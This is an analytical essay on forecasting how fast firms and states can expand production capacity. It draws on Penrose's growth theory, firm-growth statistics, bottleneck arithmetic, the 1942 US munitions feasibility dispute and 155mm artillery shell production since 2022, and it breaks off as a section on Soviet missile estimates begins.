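# Forecasting how fast firms and states can expand capacity

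## Why capacity takes time to expand, and how forecasters use that

Productive capacity is the most that a firm, agency or country can produce in a given time with the people, plant and supplies it has. Raising it takes time because organisations must hire and train workers, order machines, put up buildings and fix faults in new production lines. Economists have studied these delays since the 1950s, mostly as part of the theory of how firms grow, while military planners, intelligence analysts and energy forecasters have had to estimate them in practice. The same estimates now matter for artificial intelligence, where companies announce data centres, chips and robots in quantities far above present output. The ramp-up is the period in which an organisation moves from its present output to a higher target. Announced capacity exists only in a statement or plan, and much of the forecaster's work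 is estimating how much of it will become productive capacity, and when.

On 6 January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the United States would produce 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943. To judge such a target, a forecaster has to ask how fast output can rise from its current level, given everything that must be in place first. National wealth and determination matter only to the extent that they help put those things in place sooner. People who quote production targets also often confuse a year's total with an annual rate, but producing 60,000 aircraft during 1942 is much harder than reaching a rate of 60,000 a year by December.

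### Penrose's argument

The best-known explanation of why firms can grow only so fast comes from the economist Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She argued that management limits the growth of even a competent firm with more opportunities than it can use. Tan and Mahoney (2007) retrace her reasoning step by step in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*.

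A firm is an administrative organisation, so people with experience inside it, in practice a team, must "at least know and approve" its plans, even when others carry them out. In *Re-examining And Extending Penrose’s Growth Theory*, Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007) emphasise Penrose's description of a firm as "a collection of individuals who have experience working together". An able manager from outside lacks that experience and has to gain it by working with people who already have it, because the way the firm reaches decisions is too complex to write down as a blueprint. In the short run, then, offering higher salaries hardly increases the supply of managers with this experience, which limits how much expansion the firm can plan and run in one year.

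The cap rises with time as managers learn from each project, recruits become insiders, and problems that once needed a meeting become routine. When a project ends, the people who ran it become available, and since much of what they know is worth more inside the firm than outside, the firm has a reason to find them something new to build. Penrose's limit therefore applies to how fast a firm grows, not how large it can eventually become. But the same people run current operations and train recruits. If the firm expands faster than they can handle, operations suffer and nobody has time to train the recruits on whom next year's growth depends. Because experienced managers can absorb new ones only so fast, very fast growth in one period slows growth in the next, a prediction economists call the Penrose effect.

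A small invented firm makes the limit exact. It has 1,000 experienced workers, every two of them can train one newcomer a year, and training takes the whole year. Write $E_t$ for the number of experienced workers after $t$ years and $k$ for the newcomers each can train in a year, here 0.5. The fastest possible growth is

$$E_{t+1} = (1+k)\,E_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_t = 1{,}000 \times 1.5^{\,t}.$$

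That gives 1,500 experienced workers after one year, 2,250 after two and 3,375 after three. The doubling time at this steady growth rate is $\ln 2 / \ln 1.5$, or about 1.7 years. If a tenth of the experienced workers leave each year after doing their share of the training, growth drops from 50% to 40%. If the board announces a threefold expansion in two years, the firm cannot achieve it on any budget unless money can raise $k$. Sometimes it can, because the firm can split a job into simpler ones, buy simulators or bring back retired workers. These measures probably work better for welders than for the managers Penrose had in mind.

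If the board orders 1,000 hires in the first year anyway, the firm can train only 500 of them properly. The other 500 remain half-trained and take up 500 of the 750 training places in the second year, which leaves room for 250 new hires. Headcount goes from 1,000 to 2,000 to 2,250, a rise of 100% followed by one of 12.5%. The number of experienced workers at the end of each year is the same as on the slower path, so the faster hiring has only added to the payroll. An economist who counts employees would see this slowdown as the Penrose effect. A firm that hires exactly at its limit grows 50% every year. In this arithmetic, only firms that exceed their limit show the effect, and most firms in most years hire far below that limit, which matters when interpreting the statistical tests.

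### The price of speed

Economists also express the idea through adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing size rather than of being a given size. In the literature on Penrose, the term covers the time and effort of fitting new people into the firm, but not the purchase price of any company it buys. Models usually assume that these costs rise more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. If adding $x$ workers in a year costs $c x^2$, then adding 1,000 in one year costs $1{,}000{,}000c$, twice the $500{,}000c$ it costs to add 500 in each of two years.

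Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool called the same pattern "time compression diseconomies" in a 1989 paper on how firms build up assets such as know-how and reputation. In their example, a firm that spends on research at a steady rate over some period ends up with more know-how than one that spends at twice the rate for half as long, although both spend the same total. This happens because some of the learning has to wait for earlier results.

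If costs rise smoothly with the speed of expansion, any speed is possible at a price, which a government at war may be willing to pay, but in Penrose's strict version a fixed supply of experienced people makes some speeds impossible at any price. The late economist Paul Geroski doubted that either constraint mattered much. Lockett and colleagues report his view that adjustment costs cannot be very high, because they leave little visible trace in companies' growth records.

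### What the growth records show

The largest tests come from Sweden and the Netherlands. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a firm's past growth holds back its organic growth, meaning growth from its own hiring rather than from buying other firms. The researchers used official Swedish registers that follow individual workplaces. For each year, they sorted a firm's sites into original ones, ones it had bought or founded earlier, and ones it had bought or founded that year, which let them subtract the staff who came with a purchase. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with Dutch data that track individual employees.

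| | Sweden, 1987–1996 | Netherlands, 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 11,525 | 144,705 |
| Yearly observations per firm | about 9 | about 4.2 |
| Employees in the average firm | about 42 | about 13 |
| Effect of last year's organic growth | −0.096 | −0.440 |
| Effect of last year's acquisitions | +0.092 | −0.013 |

A coefficient of −0.096 for organic growth means that a firm that grew ten percentage points faster than usual in one year grew about one point slower the next year than it otherwise would have. The Dutch coefficient implies a slowdown of more than four points, and is larger in magnitude for firms below the median size (−0.498) than for those above it (−0.299). The slowdown also occurred among firms that had grown by at least 20% a year for three years.

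The Dutch number looks like strong support for Penrose, but I would trust its sign more than its size.

 

This kind of regression compares each firm with its own average over the years covered. With four years of data, one very good year raises the average, so the next year looks poor by comparison even if nothing has slowed. In the simplest version, growth that was pure chance would still produce a coefficient of about minus one divided by the number of years, here roughly −0.24. Headcount errors also make the coefficient more negative, since a December figure that is too high inflates one year's growth and deflates the next. When Lucini-Paioni and colleagues added earlier years to the model, the coefficient was −0.466 for the year just past and −0.130, −0.092 and −0.051 for the years before it. The steep drop in size after the first year is consistent with part of the effect being statistical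 rebound, but also with a real shortage of managers that eases over time.

The conference version of the Swedish work avoided part of this problem by analysing year-to-year changes with a method designed for short records, and its results were weaker. In it, Lockett and colleagues studied 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade. Past organic growth had a clear negative effect only in years when a firm was growing, which were 47% of the total. Across all years, the estimate was similar in size but too noisy to distinguish from zero. They defended the focus on growing years by arguing that Penrose had written about growing firms. But selecting observations by the outcome a model is meant to explain can distort the results.

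They also doubted that adjustment costs alone could explain their findings. A firm that has grown fast may have plenty of managers but have used up the easy opportunities close to its existing business, a possibility Penrose had assumed away. The two explanations can lead to different forecasts. A shell factory with a ten-year government contract has no shortage of customers, so of these two causes, only a shortage of managers can slow its growth. A company selling to a market that is filling up can slow down for either reason.

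Acquisitions may offer a way around the limit, because the buyer gets a team that already works together. In the Swedish data, firms that bought others later had faster organic growth, meaning growth without acquisitions. The Dutch firms grew slightly slower at first, and the benefit came two to four years after the purchase, most clearly when the two businesses were related but not nearly identical. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues put the net gain over four years at about 0.2 percentage points of organic growth for every ten points of growth by acquisition. Acquisitions therefore seem to help a little, once the experienced managers have finished integrating the new business.

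The study of Japanese firms in the United States comes closer to testing Penrose's mechanism, but on a far smaller sample. Tan and Mahoney followed 118 investments by 92 Japanese manufacturers that entered American industries between 1978 and 1990. They compared employment growth between the first and fourth years after entry with growth between the fourth and seventh. On average, investments that grew faster at first also grew slightly faster afterwards, contrary to the simple prediction that fast growth would lead to a slowdown. The effect depended on how many experienced people the parent company had sent over. Fast growth led to more growth where these expatriates made up a large share of the initial staff, and to a slowdown where they were few. On the published coefficients, the effect changes from negative to positive when expatriates are about 4% of staff, compared with a sample average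 of 10%. Rapid early growth also led to a slowdown in markets with erratic sales, presumably because managers had to spend time understanding the market. The parent's earlier experience in other foreign countries made no clear difference.

These effects are small, the sample lost almost two-thirds of its 324 original cases because of missing data, and the expatriate result weakens when all the conditions enter the model together. But the pattern fits Penrose's explanation better than a uniform slowdown would, because it depends on the supply of teachers. An earlier paper, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (Tan and Mahoney, 2005), reported a slowdown after fast growth in industries with much tacit knowledge, strong unions and a high degree of globalisation. *Managerial Constraints, Absorptive Capabilities and Firm Growth* (Tseng and Chien) found the effect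 among 591 Taiwanese electronics firms, though it was weaker in those that had expanded abroad. Two American studies from the 1990s, cited by Tan and Mahoney, found that franchise chains outgrew chains that opened and managed their own outlets, which also fits Penrose's explanation because franchisees bring their own management. Even so, Tan and Mahoney describe the evidence before their own as "supportive, but not robust", and that still seems about right.

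The Penrose effect therefore doesn't slow growth reliably enough to build into every forecast. It is weak or absent in firms that have experienced people to spare, in steady markets, and in averages across firms that are not trying to grow quickly. It is more useful for examining a particular plan, where a forecaster can ask who will train the new staff and what work the trainers will have to stop doing.

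### Bottlenecks, dates and totals

Managers are one input among many. Suppose that a product needs a fixed amount $a_i$ of each input $i$, and that the supply of that input in a month is $S_i$. Monthly output is then

$$Q = \min_i \frac{S_i}{a_i}.$$

The input with the smallest ratio is the bottleneck, meaning its supply limits output at that moment. A factory with enough steel for 900 shells a month, trained workers for 600 and explosive for 400 can make only 400. More steel would not raise output. If the explosive supply rises by 150%, to enough for 1,000, output rises by only 50%, to 600, because workers have become the bottleneck. Forecasters overestimate output when they track the fastest-growing input, and underestimate it when they treat today's bottleneck as permanent and the quantities $a_i$ as fixed, because engineers often redesign a product to use less of whatever is scarce. Stockpiled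 inputs can also keep output above the limit for a while.

Dates follow a similar rule with the sign reversed. The lead time of an input is the time between ordering it and being able to use it. If a plant needs $n$ inputs and its owner orders them all on the same day, the plant can start after

$$T = \max(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_n),$$

where $L_i$ is the lead time of input $i$. Steps that have to follow one another, such as a permit before the foundations, add up first, and the longest chain sets the date. The consequence that people underrate is what happens as inputs multiply. If each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and the delays are independent, ten inputs are all on time with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. For twenty inputs it is 12%. A planner can be realistic about every single item and still publish a date that the project will probably miss. Delays are seldom independent,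 since one shortage may hold up several items at once. That makes a clean run likelier than the formula implies, and also means that when things do go wrong they go wrong together.

For the total produced during a ramp-up, a straight line is a good first approximation. If output climbs steadily from a rate $r_0$ to a rate $r_1$ over a time $T$, then

$$\text{total} = \frac{r_0 + r_1}{2} \times T.$$

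The rate at the end of the period, $r_1$, is the exit rate. Roosevelt's 60,000 aircraft in twelve months required an average of 5,000 a month. A hypothetical industry that started January at 2,000 a month and grew linearly would have had to reach 8,000 a month by the end of December, an annual rate of 96,000. If output had instead grown by a constant percentage between the same two rates, the industry would have built only about 52,000 aircraft, because more of the increase would have come late in the year.

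The invented firm of 1,000 workers shows the same gap, and also how training reduces output. Suppose each experienced worker makes one unit a month, and the 500 newcomers progress evenly over the year from making nothing to making as much as everyone else. Output rises from 1,000 to 1,500 units a month, and the year's total is 15,000, compared with 18,000 a year at the exit rate. If each newcomer also takes up a fifth of an experienced worker's time, the firm loses the output of 100 workers throughout the year, and the total falls to 13,800. If each took up more than half of an experienced worker's time, the firm would make fewer than 12,000 units in the year, less than if it had hired nobody. Low output in the first year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a ramp-up is behind schedule.

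One regularity works in the optimist's favour. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour that goes into an aeroplane falls as a factory builds more of them. The usual form of this learning curve is

$$c_n = c_1\, n^{-b},$$

where $c_n$ is the cost, or the hours of labour, of the $n$th unit. Each doubling of cumulative output lowers it by the same share, $1 - 2^{-b}$. With a fall of 20% per doubling, $b$ is about 0.32, and a product that takes 1,000 hours at first takes about 227 hours by the hundredth unit and 108 by the thousandth. The same workforce then makes several times as much, so a forecaster who multiplies planned staff by present productivity will come out too low. The curve depends on units made, though, and has no calendar in it. At a steady 100 units a month, cumulative output goes from 100 to 200 in one month, but takes sixteen to go from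 1,600 to 3,200. Nor does practice on the assembly line do much about a component that every unit needs and that somebody else makes.

### The inside and the outside view

The formulas above are examples of what psychologists, following Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, call the inside view, a forecast based on the details and plan of the case itself. Its usual flaw is that the plan leaves out steps nobody thought of. The outside view ignores most of those details and starts from a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases, and its base rate, which is how often or how fast the event happened in those cases. Forecasters then adjust for whatever is special about the current case, and some evidence supports this practice.

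In the Dutch data, Lucini-Paioni and colleagues used a standard definition, counting a firm as high-growth if it started with at least ten employees and then grew by an average of at least 20% a year over three years in staff or turnover. Of their 144,705 firms, 16,203 met it, or about one in nine. Someone judging a company's plan to grow that fast could start with that rate before looking at the product. The true rate for an ordinary young firm is probably lower, because the sample leaves out surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees in the final year and so contains too few companies that stayed small.

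The main weakness of the method is that the forecaster has to choose the class, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose the question is how much a Japanese company's new American operation will expand over three years. In Tan and Mahoney's sample, employment rose by an average of 186% between the first and fourth years and by 47% between the fourth and seventh. *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants* gives a three-year growth rate of 30% for the average plant, which was three years old, and an estimated 20% for a six-year-old plant. All four figures describe Japanese manufacturing in the United States. They differ because the operations were of different ages and because the unit is a single plant in *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants* but everything a parent company owns in an industry in Tan and Mahoney's sample. Growth also varied widely around the averages. In the early period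 of Tan and Mahoney's sample, the standard deviation was more than twice the mean.

A narrower reference class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, sometimes only one or two. No formula gives the right width, and a forecaster who already favours a conclusion can usually find a respectable class that supports it. The best protection is to choose the class before looking up its growth rates, or to try several and report how much the results differ. In January 1942 the United States was about to stop making private cars. The candidate classes included the peacetime growth of the American aircraft industry, the aircraft programme of 1917 and 1918, and the previous eighteen months of rearmament, but none of them involved a similar halt in car production.

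## Munitions in the United States in 1942 and artillery shells since 2022

The people judging Roosevelt's targets had no good reference class, so they assessed the targets input by input. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to run the war economy. Its head, Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears, asked a three-man Planning Committee to check the programme. Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist, chaired the committee. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics who later won the Nobel prize in economics, ran its research section. Their argument with the Army over how much the country could produce became known as the feasibility dispute.

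Nathan, who was not a pessimist by nature, had helped win adoption of the Victory Program, the plan for arming the country and its allies. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* described him as "an all-out expansionist even in the early days of defense".

### How Kuznets and Nathan tested the programme

Nathan presented a rough estimate at the committee's first meeting, on 20 February 1942. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), he put national income at $105–110 billion for 1942, out of which the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction. For 1943, the figures were about $125 billion and $60 billion. Pay and food for the armed forces would take another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943.

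The programme had already exceeded those totals. In December 1941, plans for 1942 came to $35 billion, which was within them, but by February additions for allies, merchant ships, the Navy and new plant had raised the schedule to $47 billion. The longer-range goal was to spend $140–150 billion by September 1943. The committee estimated that production, pay and food from January 1942 to that date would come to about $100 billion. Spending before 1942 was too small to make up the difference, since *National Product, War and Prewar* (Kuznets, 1944) put war outlays for 1940 and 1941 together at only about $15 billion.

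Kuznets developed the analysis more fully in a study that historians date to March 1942. A Hoover Institution review of *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, describes the study's four parts.

The first part dealt with national product. Kuznets started from output in 1941, projected its growth, and subtracted what civilians, civilian industry and the distribution of goods would need. The remainder was the most that could go to the war. Where he had to guess, he generally chose the assumption that left more for the war, so the limit was generous. The method showed that orders which looked reasonable one by one added up to more than the economy could produce, which no purchasing officer could see from his own orders alone. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) stresses how new this kind of accounting was.

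Kuznets next examined supplies of raw materials, which a dollar total does not measure. For 1942 he expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder, and probably critical shortages of aluminium, vanadium, wool and toluol, the chemical used to make TNT. He wrote that the munitions programme for 1943 "seems to be impossible" for lack of copper, zinc, nickel, rubber and ammonium nitrate. He also expected acute shortages of steel and aluminium after essential civilian needs were met.

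Factories and machine tools looked somewhat better overall. But Kuznets compared the number of tools the programme needed with the rate at which toolmakers were shipping them, and found that for certain scarce types, the tools required in 1942 would take more than two years to deliver.

He considered labour the most fundamental limit after foreign raw materials that were hard to replace. He again used low estimates, this time of the people needed for war production, civilian production, farming and the armed forces, but the total was still "beyond the bounds of possible labor supply".

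The committee also asked whether ships could carry what the factories made. In the First World War, each soldier sent abroad had needed 7.9 tons of cargo space for equipment and supplies, and the Army now assumed at least ten. If shipping was the bottleneck, additional tanks built for a large army overseas would sit in warehouses at the ports.

Nathan asked Kuznets to distinguish goals that the country could meet as things stood ("minimum feasibility"), goals it could meet "with an all-out effort" ("realistic maximum feasibility"), and goals it could meet only "under ideal conditions". The distinction matters because targets serve different purposes. A president can announce the ideal figure to impress the enemy, but an official deciding which factory gets next month's steel needs the realistic maximum, because steel used for a tank that has no engine is unavailable for other products.

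### Somervell's objections

Nathan concluded that the board should improve its scheduling and stretch out the goals for 1942 through 1943. A major invasion of Europe, which the Army hoped to launch in 1943, would then have to wait until at least 1944.

General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief supply officer, agreed about the scheduling but rejected everything else. He called the data unreliable, said the economists did not understand production, and recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". His rudeness has helped the economists' reputation, but his objections had some merit.

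Somervell argued that the differences between Kuznets's probabilities were too small in percentage terms to justify rewriting the whole programme. In the February figures, the schedule for 1942 exceeded the feasible total by $7 billion, or 15% of the schedule. That feasible total rested on a forecast of national income. Kuznets's later accounts put national income at $133.6 billion, at least a fifth above the forecast. Higher prices and a broader definition explain some of the difference, but a forecast with such a wide margin of error could not, on its own, rule out a programme of $47 billion.

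Somervell also preferred the judgement of people responsible for production to that of a board of "economists and statisticians". Another argument for high targets, which he did not make, is that factory managers find substitutes and shortcuts when they have to, and have little reason to look for them when a target is easy to meet. Nelson had acted on similar reasoning in February, when he decided that industry should make every effort to meet the schedule even though he knew it exceeded the estimate.

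The answer to Somervell is that a target the economy cannot meet does damage well before the deadline. Suppose two factories each need 100 tonnes of steel and 100 engines to build 100 vehicles, but the country has only 150 tonnes of steel and 150 engines. If a planner gives each factory 75 tonnes and 75 engines, the country gets 150 vehicles. If one factory instead secures 100 tonnes and 50 engines, and the other secures 50 tonnes and 100 engines, each can finish only 50 vehicles. The country then gets 100 vehicles, with 50 tonnes of steel left over at one factory and 50 engines at the other.

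In 1942, according to HistoryNet, US military purchasing agencies often signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could build with the materials available, and manufacturers overstated their needs to get a larger share. Secretary of War Henry Stimson compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone". *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains how the priority system broke down. Officials were supposed to rank contracts from A-1 downwards, but nobody wanted the blame for delaying a project, so they rated so many contracts A-1 that the rating guaranteed nothing. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war agencies, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped for short periods that summer and autumn because materials had run out.

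The economists won the dispute late in 1942. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, reluctantly accepted their case, and the military chiefs cut their programme and postponed parts of it. Histories of the dispute usually give the goal for 1943 as about $93 billion before the cut and $80 billion after it. The board also announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which limited each agency's programme by rationing steel, copper and aluminium.

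### Were the economists right?

The available measures of output do not match the goals exactly, either in coverage or in prices.

| | 1942 | 1943 | Coverage and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible output, estimated in February 1942 | $40bn | $60bn | Munitions and war construction |
| Goal before the cut | $47bn | about $93bn | Broadly the same |
| Goal after the cut | – | about $80bn | Broadly the same |
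| War outlay, from Kuznets | $48.0bn | $78.9bn (annual rate, first half) | Also includes pay and food; current prices |
| War Production Board index | $31.6bn | $56.4bn | Munitions only; mostly August 1943 prices |
| Kuznets's later estimate, from Landon-Lane and Rockoff | $28.7bn | $48.2bn | War output, adjusted for wartime inefficiency |

The outlay figures come closest to a fair comparison. Subtracting the committee's own allowances for pay and food leaves about $41 billion for 1942 and $69 billion for 1943. The 1943 figure is probably too high, since the armed forces and their payroll were growing fast. By this rough calculation, industry produced almost exactly what the economists had called feasible for 1942. In 1943 it produced somewhat more than their February estimate, but less than even the reduced goal.

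The match for 1942 was partly luck. The committee had expected the war, including pay and food, to take about 44% of national income. In Kuznets's accounts it took 36% of a much larger total, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. Kuznets also warned that nobody could properly compare the price of a bomber in 1942 with that of any peacetime good, partly because similar-looking weapons changed so much from year to year.

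In 1942, American factories built about 48,000 of the 60,000 aircraft Roosevelt had asked for. In 1943, they built about 86,000 of the 125,000 he had asked for. Wartime production peaked in 1944 at just over 96,000 (Gropman, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, 1996).

So the economists were right that the original programme was too large. Whether their reasons were right is harder to judge, because the programme they made their forecast for was cut. Kuznets predicted crippling shortages of copper, steel and aluminium in 1943. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the declines to falling orders rather than a lack of capacity. A larger programme might have caused the shortages he predicted, or manufacturers might have found ways round them. The production lines that stopped in 1942 are better evidence for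 his view, because they stopped before the cut.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff also doubt that the board's controls did much to raise output. The Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions production had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They think the early delays reflected the time it takes to build and equip factories. In their statistical tests, growth in most kinds of munitions output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Growth in combat and motor vehicle output did not speed up after Pearl Harbor, probably because the Army could take trucks straight from civilian production lines. If they are right, the economists identified a real limit on output, but the planners deserve less credit for how quickly industry approached it.

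The date of the invasion is weak evidence for or against Nathan's forecast. The Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, which fits the forecast. But Roosevelt had agreed in July 1942, before the dispute came to a head, to land in North Africa first, and that campaign tied up troops and ships well into 1943. British reluctance and German submarines also delayed the invasion. Production figures show that the Army would not have had everything it had ordered for an invasion in 1943, but not whether one would have succeeded with the weapons then available. The dispute had a clearer effect on the size of the armed forces. Edelstein treats it as a key step in settling that size, and the services, which had asked for 14 million people, peaked at 12 million.

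### Artillery shells since 2022

The 155-millimetre shell is the standard round for American howitzers. In 2022 Ukraine was firing about 8,000 a day, mostly from American stocks. The United States was making about 14,000 a month, so a year's production would have lasted Ukraine about three weeks.

The Army planned to produce 100,000 artillery shells a month. Its acquisition chief, Doug Bush, gave an intermediate target of 60,000 and the end of 2025 as the date for reaching the full rate (U.S. Army, *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*). A Pentagon plan set the deadline at October 2025. In June 2025, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (Defense One, 2025) reported that the Army would probably miss that deadline by only a few months. By July, the date had moved to the spring of 2026 (Minadeo, 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*).

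Output had not risen by spring. The Department of War Office of Inspector General published its *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* in July 2026, and Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reported the findings plant by plant. The table combines these findings with the Army's earlier statements, a 2024 figure from Army Recognition and an update in Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

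| Date | Shells a month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 14,500 | Defense One |
| During 2024 | 30,000 | Army Recognition |
| Late summer 2024 | 40,000 | Minadeo |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | Minadeo |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | Breaking Defense |
| July 2026 | 36,000 | Portal Obronny |

The apparent fall from 40,000 to 36,000 shells a month may only reflect different ways of counting. The inspector general's figure of 36,000 deserves more weight because his office was checking the programme rather than defending it. At that rate the Army makes about 430,000 shells a year, but it had expected to make more than a million in 2026.

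In the late summer of 2024, a forecaster could have done better than the official plan by extrapolating from past output. Monthly output had risen by about 25,500 shells in thirty months. Adding shells at the same rate would give about 52,000 a month in October 2025, and growth at the same percentage rate would give about 64,000. Actual output was lower than both estimates, but the plan's figure of 100,000 was further off. The plan assumed that output would grow several times faster in the last fourteen months than it had until then, because new plants would start on time.

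The European Union also missed its deadline, though it had promised deliveries rather than production. In March 2023 its governments promised Ukraine one million artillery rounds within twelve months. By the deadline they had delivered a little over half, according to Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and they reached a million only towards the end of 2024. Many of the rounds came from existing stocks, so the total overstates what European factories added in that time. It also excludes shells that those factories made for other customers. Announced figures for Europe's annual production capacity don't measure output either, since a factory can have capacity without the orders or explosives to use it.

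### Metal, explosive and loading lines

A complete round needs a metal body, an explosive filling, a fuze, a primer and a propellant charge, and different plants make most of these. Plants that do the same job add to one another, while the scarcest component sets the limit. If $M_j$ is the number of shell bodies that plant $j$ makes in a month, $L$ the number of shells that the loading plants can fill, and $X$ the number for which there is enough explosive and propellant, then

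$$Q = \min\left(\sum_j M_j,\; L,\; X\right).$$

The bottleneck seems to have moved during the ramp-up. Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* reported that explosives and propellants were the main difficulty in May 2024, when the Army opened its new metal-parts plant in Mesquite, Texas. Two years later, the inspector general named metal parts as "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026).

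| Metal-parts plant | Monthly goal | March 2026 | Share of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 | 43% |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 | 100% |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 | 67% |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 | 46% |

The plants made enough bodies for 46,000 shells, but the Army finished only 36,000. Some bodies may have been in stock or on their way to be filled. Something other than metal may also have limited output that month, in which case fixing the metal plants alone would raise output less than the table suggests.

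In late 2022 the Army gave General Dynamics, which already ran the Scranton plant, a contract to set up three production lines in Mesquite, Texas. New machinery would have taken too long, so the company bought equipment made for the M107, a shell from the 1950s, and tried to adapt it to the newer M795, which has different specifications. Officials knew that nobody had shown the process could meet American standards, but they accepted what they called a "high-risk, high-reward" approach because the machines were available. Within seven months the company was missing milestones. In August 2025 the Army ordered it to stop work. By then the plant had cost $469 million and had produced no acceptable parts. White (2026) reported in *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* that the inspector general expected none before September 2026.

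Two supply-chain managers, Gaffney and Eidenire, conclude that spreading production across several smaller facilities worked, while the one large facility with untested equipment struggled. The formula gives a reason to expect this. If one of four plants fails, the country loses only that plant's output, but if a single plant makes a component that every shell needs, its failure stops all shell production. Bush had made the same argument for having several sources at each step.

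The record only partly fits their lesson. The two smaller metal-parts plants came closest to their goals. But Scranton, an established plant with the largest goal, fell 20,000 shell bodies a month short because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Scranton and Ingersoll together account for 25,000 of the 55,000 missing bodies, and Mesquite accounts for the rest. A forecaster who had given Mesquite only an even chance of working would still have expected 86,000 bodies a month, nearly twice the actual number. A plant's size may matter less than how much new or rebuilt machinery it has to get running. With only four plants, three of them under the same company, nobody can separate the effects of size and machinery.

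The other steps look better, though several of the new plants are years away from opening. New propellant plants opened ahead of schedule, according to Gaffney and Eidenire. For loading, the Army has modernised its plant in Iowa and added lines in Kansas and Arkansas, and it plans to reach 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. It also awarded a $635 million contract for another complex in Iowa, only two months before the original deadline (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). The United States has not made TNT since 1986 and relies on imports. A TNT plant under construction in Kentucky should open in early 2029, about four and a half years after the Army signed the contract.

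Under a revised plan, General Dynamics will pay to finish two of the production lines at Mesquite, which will make 20,000 shell bodies a month, and other suppliers will provide 9,000 more a month by December 2028. If Scranton and Ingersoll also reach their goals, total output will reach exactly 100,000 a month, more than three years later than planned. The inspector general was not convinced, because the Army had not explained how a plant that had produced nothing would reach its new rate.

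### What total war changed

Money alone does not explain the difference between 1942 and 2022. The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing 155-millimetre shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026), but many suppliers had no assurance that demand would last. Gaffney and Eidenire cite a National Defense Industrial Association survey in which 56% of members named the lack of a contract to justify expansion as a barrier to raising output quickly, and 41% named the technical workforce. In 1942, by contrast, the government had ordered more than industry could make.

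The wartime government could also take resources from the rest of the economy. About five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. By Kuznets's figures, annual war outlays rose by $36 billion between 1941 and 1942, while net civilian investment fell from $13.1 billion to $0.5 billion. That fall covered about a third of the increase in war spending, and most of the rest came from higher total output and higher prices. Consumer spending still rose in dollar terms. Car makers stopped building cars and converted their factories, and Ford built a huge bomber plant at Willow Run. Outside a total war, no government would order an industry to stop supplying its customers so that it could make shells.

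US munitions output rose by 78% between 1942 and 1943 on the War Production Board's index, while US output of 155-millimetre shells grew by about 26% a year between early 2022 and March 2026. The comparison is rough, because the index covers everything from ships to radios and factories could shift between products.

Skilled workers were harder to find in 1942, as they are now. In the ammunition plants that Gaffney and Eidenire heard about, operators kept machine settings on folded paper in their pockets and marked the order of steps with tape. When such a plant adds a night shift, managers tend to move the best operators to it and leave trainees on the day shift. Penrose described a similar problem with managers. The evidence from the plants is one insider's account, backed by Gaffney and Eidenire's experience at Coca-Cola and other companies, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

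Even in total war, factories took time to build, and the rapid expansion of 1942 depended on work that had begun well before. Britain and France were placing orders with American factories in 1939 and 1940, and American aid to the Allies under Lend-Lease began in March 1941. War outlays more than quadrupled in 1941, almost quadrupled again in 1942, and then rose by about two-thirds to the rate of early 1943. Gropman places the peak of munitions output in late 1943 and early 1944, about two years after Pearl Harbor but nearly four years after the first large foreign orders. A forecaster who uses the American war effort as a reference class should measure the expansion from those orders.

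## American estimates of Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

Analysts forecasting the Soviet stock of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) did not know which factory made them, whereas Kuznets could look up how fast American toolmakers were shipping machines. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to expect a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States. *The Missile Gap Controversy* (Licklider, 1970) traces the argument to official estimates that this might happen between 1960 and 1964. By late 1961 it was clear that the United States was ahead.

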